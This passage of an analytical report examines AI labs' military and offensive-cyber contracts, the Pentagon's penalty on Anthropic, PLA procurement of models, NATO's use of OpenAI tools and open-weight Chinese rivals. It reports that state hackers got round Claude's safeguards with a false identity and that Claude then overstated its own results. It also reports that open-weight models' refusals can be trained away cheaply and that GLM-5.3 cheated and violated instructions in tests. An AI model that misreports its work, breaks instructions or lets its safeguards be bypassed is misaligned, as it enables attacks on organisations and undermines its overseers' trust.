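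Much less is public about the other suppliers' terms. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* counts eight companies with agreements for classified systems by 1 May, including Google and xAI (now part of SpaceX). The list of seven reported elsewhere also includes Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Reflection AI. Hegseth had made "any lawful use" compulsory, so each company presumably accepted some version of it. OpenAI had asked the department to offer all labs the terms it had received, but it is not known whether Google or SpaceX obtained, or wanted, the same additions on surveillance.

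OpenAI's approach would not work for every supplier. Nvidia publishes models that anyone can download, and Reflection was set up to build such models. An agency that runs a downloaded model on its own machines can leave out the supplier's filters and train away the model's refusals, so the contract's wording would be almost the only limit left. Microsoft and Amazon sell other companies' models as well as their own. Anthropic's usage policy reached the Pentagon through agreements with such resellers, so a Microsoft or Amazon contract that mentions only lawful use might still incorporate a lab's own rules.

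### OpenAI's statement about the NSA

On 2 March, after critics complained that the contract was vague on surveillance, OpenAI announced additions to it. OpenAI also said the department had confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the company's services. Serving those agencies would require a new agreement.

The statement may have sounded broader than it was. OpenAI published the two new clauses. Both concern surveillance of Americans, and neither mentions the NSA. The exclusion may be in an unpublished part of the contract, or it may be an assurance outside the contract. The Intercept (2026) found that the company's shifting messages that week raised more questions about what it would do for the government. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026), the revised agreement had reportedly not been signed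 by 3 March.

The statement also did not mention Cyber Command. OpenAI already had its October 2025 contract with the command, which is not formally an intelligence agency, so the company could serve it without breaking its commitment on the NSA. Critics had complained mainly about domestic spying, for which the NSA was the obvious worry. Excluding the NSA would have been much less reassuring to someone worried about offensive hacking.

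The boundary separates Cyber Command from the NSA, which share a commander and a campus. If a Cyber Command team used an OpenAI model to find a flaw in a foreign router and told NSA colleagues, who then exploited it to collect intelligence, the NSA would have benefited from OpenAI's service without using it. The published terms do not cover such a case.

It is uncertain whether the March statement still holds. No new agreement between OpenAI and the NSA is publicly known, but the joint task force on top-secret networks is reportedly considering OpenAI's models for both the NSA and Cyber Command, and the NSA's use would seem to require a new agreement. If OpenAI takes part in the testing scheme that the June executive order set up, the NSA may already be using its models for tests under separate terms. Microsoft can also sell OpenAI's models for top-secret work under its own contracts, and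 the March statement does not make clear whether the exclusion covers those sales.

### Whether the penalty taught labs to yield

One reading of these events is that the Pentagon made an example of Anthropic and the other labs learned from it. OpenAI signed on the day of the deadline, and most of the leading American suppliers had followed by May. Judge Lin found that officials wanted to make a public example of the company, and trade associations for government contractors told her court that their members feared similar treatment. Anthropic's brief lists milder tools the department could have used, including ending the contract. The department's choice of a rare and severe one makes more sense if officials were also thinking of other suppliers.

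The order of events counts against this reading. OpenAI removed its military ban two years before the dispute, and Google dropped its list of forbidden applications one year before. Anthropic was allowing offensive hacking by January 2026. If Hegseth was right that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns, those suppliers had little to give up when the penalty came. He had an obvious reason to exaggerate their willingness, and OpenAI did negotiate for limits on the same two uses. But the labs' earlier changes came before the penalty and need another explanation, such as the hope of government business, worry about China or a sincere change of mind about defence work.

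On the opposite reading, Anthropic refused the Pentagon and still did well. Its revenue more than tripled within months, its valuation rose, and Harris and Cho report a surge in public use of Claude. White House officials met Amodei in April to discuss working together on Mythos, even as the government defended its blacklisting of the company in court. A lab could conclude that it can keep a limit the Pentagon opposes if its model is good enough.

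Anthropic's growth is weaker evidence than it seems, because the courts shielded the company from most of the penalty. The government cited Anthropic's rising valuation to show that the company had not been harmed. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California replied that the valuation reflected the injunction, which had restored the conditions that existed before the ban. Companies that sell to the military never had to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon for long. A lab that expected to lose in court would have less reason for confidence, and the September ruling makes such a loss more likely than it looked in August.

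The two readings are also about surveillance and weapons, and neither applies easily to hacking. Anthropic's skill at hacking was part of what made officials want to keep working with it, so the company may have been able to refuse surveillance and weapons uses because it supplied hacking capability. Its survival doesn't show that a lab could refuse offensive cyber work and be treated as gently, and no frontier lab is publicly known to have tried.

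The evidence best fits a mixed explanation, in which labs relaxed their limits on military work before anyone punished them, and the penalty then made the few remaining limits harder to keep or restore. Anthropic made the important change to its limits on hacking before the penalty, but the public record is too thin to show when other labs loosened theirs.

### Documents that would decide between the readings

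Drafts of the classified-network agreements would be the most useful evidence, because they would show what each lab asked for before and after 27 February. If Google's January draft required its approval for offensive cyber operations and the version it signed in the spring did not, that would be strong evidence that the penalty led Google to loosen its limits. If the January draft already allowed every lawful use, there was no limit for the penalty to loosen. Such drafts exist for Anthropic, whose emails with Michael became part of the court record, so they can be released at least when a dispute reaches a judge.

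Publishing the final terms would reveal more about hacking, though less about motives. A lab could state in one sentence whether its government customers may use its models for offensive operations, and in another whether its filters block that use. Anthropic's position became public only because the company sued and had to describe its policy.

Later policy changes will also help show why labs accepted their current terms. If the full appeals court sides with Anthropic and other labs respond by restoring some limits, fear of designation was probably holding them back. If they leave their terms unchanged after such a ruling, they probably accepted them for other reasons. The timing of any new agreement between OpenAI and the NSA would also be informative. OpenAI gave its assurance under public criticism, so a quiet change after the criticism had faded would suggest that the limit depended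 on public attention.

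## Whether other countries' armed forces create the same demand

A common argument for supplying military hackers is that China will have offensive models whatever American labs do, so a lab that holds back gives up an advantage and prevents nothing. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes a similar fear about competition with China among opponents of a voluntary slowdown in AI. The argument holds only if a foreign army's demand for hacking models affects what that country's labs train, or if those labs develop the skill for other reasons. In both cases, they must do so without much help from American models.

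### What the Chinese army asks for

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) posts many of its purchases on a public website. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a report from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, covers 2,857 notices of AI contracts awarded in 2023 and 2024. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations, of which only 338 won more than one. More than three-quarters of the suppliers won a single contract in two years, which gave them little basis for planning a product. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of requests for proposals from the same two years, and cyber is among the fields it covers.

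Both datasets end just before the Chinese lab DeepSeek became famous in January 2025. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found dozens of notices over the following spring and summer that called for tools built on DeepSeek's models. The website posts around 25,000 notices a day, or about 4.5 million in six months, so even 90 DeepSeek notices would be one in 50,000. Reuters journalists saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that involved DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen, according to the Taipei Times (2025). These counts leave out secret purchases, which hacking units have the most reason to make.

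Most of the known requests have little to do with hacking. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick) describes a unit that wanted DeepSeek for translation, drafting documents and analysing flight paths, and another that wanted it to help control groups of drones. The threat-intelligence company Recorded Future (2025) concluded that the PLA had probably bought generative AI for intelligence work.

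Much of the money also goes to companies other than the labs. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so a contractor can build a military tool on one without paying the company or telling it. Cheung and Lau found that private contractors had won most of the DeepSeek-related awards, and that one of the biggest awards went to 100 Trust, whose defence contracts are for AI hardware. In the study of Chinese facial recognition, by contrast, the police hired the firms that wrote the algorithms. Labs have less reason to train their next models for military tools that earn them nothing.

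### A cyber range and some visits to Zhipu

One known request does concern hacking. In March 2025 a military unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber range, a practice network on which staff can attack and defend computers. McFaul and Bresnick report that the range had to work with "DeepSeek and other large models" and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (IANS, 2026) describes a notice dated 10 July that uses the same two phrases, so the notice may belong to the same project.

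Like the US Army's ECHOTRIBBLE request, the notice shows only what a buyer wants. A range can train attackers or give defenders a realistic opponent. McFaul and Bresnick list offensive hacking among the uses the PLA is trying out, but say that public documents give them little insight into it. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, which summarises an article about the notices that they and Probasco wrote for *Foreign Affairs*, lists cyber defence.

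The best evidence of direct contact between a Chinese lab and military hackers comes from two committees of the US House of Representatives. According to IANS, they reported in November 2026 that people associated with a PLA cyber-intelligence unit had visited the Beijing headquarters of Zhipu several times, most recently in August. Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, makes the GLM models. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed. The visitors may have wanted help with an ordinary installation, since the PLA had asked in October 2024 for GLM models on an office network.

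Even if the visitors did ask for hacking skill, their August visit came too late to affect GLM-5.3, which Zhipu announced on 14 August and released that month. The model was far better at hacking than GLM-5.2, but Zhipu calls this skill "emergent", much as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Zhipu as saying that it kept the same base model and that "every gain comes from post-training", the stages after pretraining, which a customer could influence most easily.

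Zhipu also has civilian reasons to want this skill. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that the company published a list of 2,436 flaws the model had found in 269 open-source projects, and planned to reserve the model's most sensitive features for vetted security partners. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help China's leading labs bear heavy losses. A lab with that support can survive without army contracts, but it may also find it harder to turn the army down.

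### State hackers who simply open an account

A state's hackers can use a model without their government buying anything. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used the ordinary version of Claude Code to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. The hackers had given the model a false account of who they were. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, but Claude's reports to the hackers overstated its results and sometimes included passwords that did not work. Anthropic published few technical details, so outsiders could not easily check who was responsible.

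This campaign is good evidence that state hackers find language models useful, but it does little to show that their demand leads labs to develop offensive capability. The group paid Anthropic ordinary fees at most, and Anthropic closed the group's accounts and improved its detection of such use. If covert use affects how a lab trains its models at all, it probably encourages tighter safeguards.

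The hackers' choice of model also counts against the race argument. They could have used DeepSeek, a Chinese model, for free and unobserved, but they chose Claude, whose American maker could watch them, presumably because it was better at the job. Chinese models have improved since then. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that hackers had used DeepSeek against organisations in 14 countries, though it does not link those hackers to any government. Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China's Nation-State Hacking Operations* explains that such models appeal to state groups because the groups can run them on their own machines without the restrictions on Claude or ChatGPT.

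### NATO's 300 billion tokens

Among America's allies, NATO has the largest publicly known use of a frontier lab's cyber models. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that it gives NATO's core institutions access through the alliance's communications and information agency, and that NATO had used up to 300 billion tokens a month. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at its long simulated network attacks, so NATO's peak monthly use would cover 3,000 such attempts. Staff typing questions would use far fewer tokens, which suggests that software agents are reading large amounts of code or network data.

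The business is probably modest for OpenAI all the same. At an invented average price of $2 per million tokens, NATO would pay

300,000 × $2 = $600,000

in its busiest month. Twelve such months would bring in $7.2 million, about 0.04% of OpenAI's 2025 run rate.

OpenAI describes the work as defending allied networks, and its other European examples are defensive too. CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency team, used the models to help find six flaws in MikroTik's router software and reported them to the company, which fixed them. The EU's cyber agency found four flaws in software that EU institutions use. Ukraine's digital ministry is using Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for vetted security users, to protect civilian infrastructure.

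The Crossed Swords exercise is closer to offence. NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn runs it every year, and OpenAI supported the 2026 edition, in which participants used Daybreak to build and deploy AI agents "for cyber operations". *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026) also reports that OpenAI helped with these agents. OpenAI does not call the exercise offensive, but others do. NATO Allied Command Transformation, which develops the alliance's forces, wrote that the 2023 edition would train specialists to conduct "full-spectrum offensive cyber operations". mnemonic, a security company that took part in 2025, called it "mainly centered on offensive cyber activities", with some defensive work. *Maryland National Guard participates in Crossed Swords 25 with Estonian partners* (Hoover) reports that the 2025 edition had 240 participants from about 45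 countries.

The exercise therefore trains offensive skills, although OpenAI's agents may have worked only on its defensive parts. It began as technical training for red teams, which play the opponent in drills. But Estonian World's *Cyber exercise Crossed Swords starts in Tallinn* quotes the centre's director, Tõnis Saar, on a broader need for a "wartime mentality, including strong offensive cyber capabilities".

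An exercise like this can influence a lab without breaking its rules. The owners of the practice network have agreed to the attack, so it counts as authorised testing. Military operators can see where an agent gets stuck, and the lab's staff may learn of it. OpenAI says NATO's use "creates lessons" for defenders across the alliance, but does not say whether it trains models on them.

### Britain and Israel

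Britain's known access to Mythos is through tests by AISI, a civilian body in the science ministry. The National Cyber Force, which the Ministry of Defence runs jointly with GCHQ, the signals-intelligence agency, carries out offensive operations. No public contract or official statement shows the force using a frontier lab's model. AISI's findings could still reach the force through the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ and advises the public on threats from AI. OpenAI's briefings for the Five Eyes countries may also have reached British intelligence staff. Neither possibility is evidence that Britain has asked a lab for anything.

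More is known about the Israeli military's use of AI, though not about its use for hacking. The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the military's use of Microsoft's and OpenAI's models had risen sharply after the attacks of October 2023, partly to transcribe and translate intercepted communications. The Guardian reported the next month that Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence agency, had been training its own language model on intercepted Arabic. Unit 8200 also conducts cyber operations, but neither report describes using a language model to break into a network.

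In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after reports that the military had used Microsoft's cloud to store huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. A supplier can cut off services in this way only while the customer depends on the supplier's computers.

### An agency with its own copy

An agency can avoid that dependence by downloading an open-weight model, which anyone can copy. It can run the model on a classified network, train it on secret material and keep using it after the lab objects or closes. The lab does not see how the agency trains or uses the model. Refusals are also a minor obstacle, since the House Homeland Security Committee estimates that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

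Running such a model can also be cheap. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which made the least progress of the three.

An agency gives up some skill, but the loss has been shrinking. In July, AISI reported a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI (2026) likewise judged GLM-5.2's cyber skill similar to that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. However, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own software-engineering test. On the general-ability view, GLM-5.2 should compare similarly with Opus 4.6 in both areas, unless the tests differ in ways unrelated to skill.

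GLM-5.3 came closer still, at least to Mythos Preview, the earlier Mythos model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested it for Anthropic and found that it could build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview can. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in one browser test GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. GLM-5.3, made by Zhipu, appeared four months after Mythos Preview. Anthropic has an interest in these results because it competes with Zhipu and favours tighter control of such models, but CAISI also found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model, in an assessment that Fasano and colleagues quote.

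The newest closed models were already well ahead of GLM-5.3. eWeek reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, against 78.0% for Mythos 5, which had come out two months earlier. On another test, with a six-hour limit, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. The House Homeland Security Committee is right that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in hacking, but they have not caught up.

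An agency that lost Mythos 5 and fell back on GLM-5.3 would therefore complete about half as many tasks in the same time. It could run the model for longer, but that might not help with the hardest tasks. Being months behind is also a bigger disadvantage for an attacker than it may seem, because defenders with the newer model may already have found and patched the flaws that the older model can find. The lag would matter much less against a target that patches slowly.

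A Western agency has other reasons to hesitate before using Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that they may behave in ways that ordinary tests do not detect. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model carried out some multistage attacks in Irregular's tests but violated instructions in others. That matters to an operator who has told an agent to stay within one network. Cyber Command is nonetheless building systems that let its operators use free Chinese models, so it evidently considers them worth having in reserve.

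### Chinese labs hold some skill back

The supply of such substitutes may shrink. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to strengthen its safety controls. Ding and Anderson report that in the following months Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive abilities of their new models, and that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship. In October China's commerce ministry had proposed an export ban on AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets.

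A simple race argument would not predict this, since labs competing to arm their country would be unlikely to make their public models worse at hacking. But an export ban does not stop a lab from supplying its own army. Charles Li, an analyst at the cyber research group TeamT5, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees these capabilities as "strategic assets". If Chinese labs give the PLA fuller versions than they release, tests of public models will understate the PLA's capabilities.

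These weaker models could also help show whether American labs can separate hacking skill from coding skill. If Tencent's new model, Hy4, codes as well as its rivals but is much worse at hacking, the two skills are easier to separate than the general-ability view suggests. A lab could then leave most hacking skill out of its models for ordinary customers and add it for the NSA.

### How far the race argument goes

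There is fairly good evidence for one part of the race argument, that some Chinese labs can match an American model's hacking skill within months and that China's army wants to use that skill. There is much less evidence that the army's wishes explain the labs' progress. The labs sell the same models to programmers and security companies, and in most of the PLA notices, the army asks contractors to adapt what already exists.

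The claim that all this would happen whatever American labs did is the weakest part of the argument. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, which found that military researchers had trained their own systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Chinese commercial labs reportedly do the same. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic has claimed that three of them sent Claude millions of queries through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Many Chinese models also depend on American-designed chips. If American labs trained less hacking skill into their models, Chinese labs would have less to copy, though nobody has shown how much the hacking skill of Chinese models depends on copying.

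Someone could accept the whole argument without concluding that American labs should train models to attack. McFaul and Bresnick use the PLA's notices to argue for tighter limits on China's access to American chips. A rival's offensive model is also a reason to give hospitals and banks better defensive models.

The clearest support for the race argument would be a PLA contract paying a lab such as Zhipu to train a model on hacking tasks, or a record of what the visitors to its headquarters requested. The argument would also be stronger if Chinese models stayed about four months behind after American labs had cut off most of the copying. If the gap instead widened to a year or more, American labs' own choices would matter a great deal. If the PLA's requests for hacking tools tended to follow announcements of new American models or programmes such as ECHOTRIBBLE, American activity would be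 creating part of the demand that people cite to justify it.
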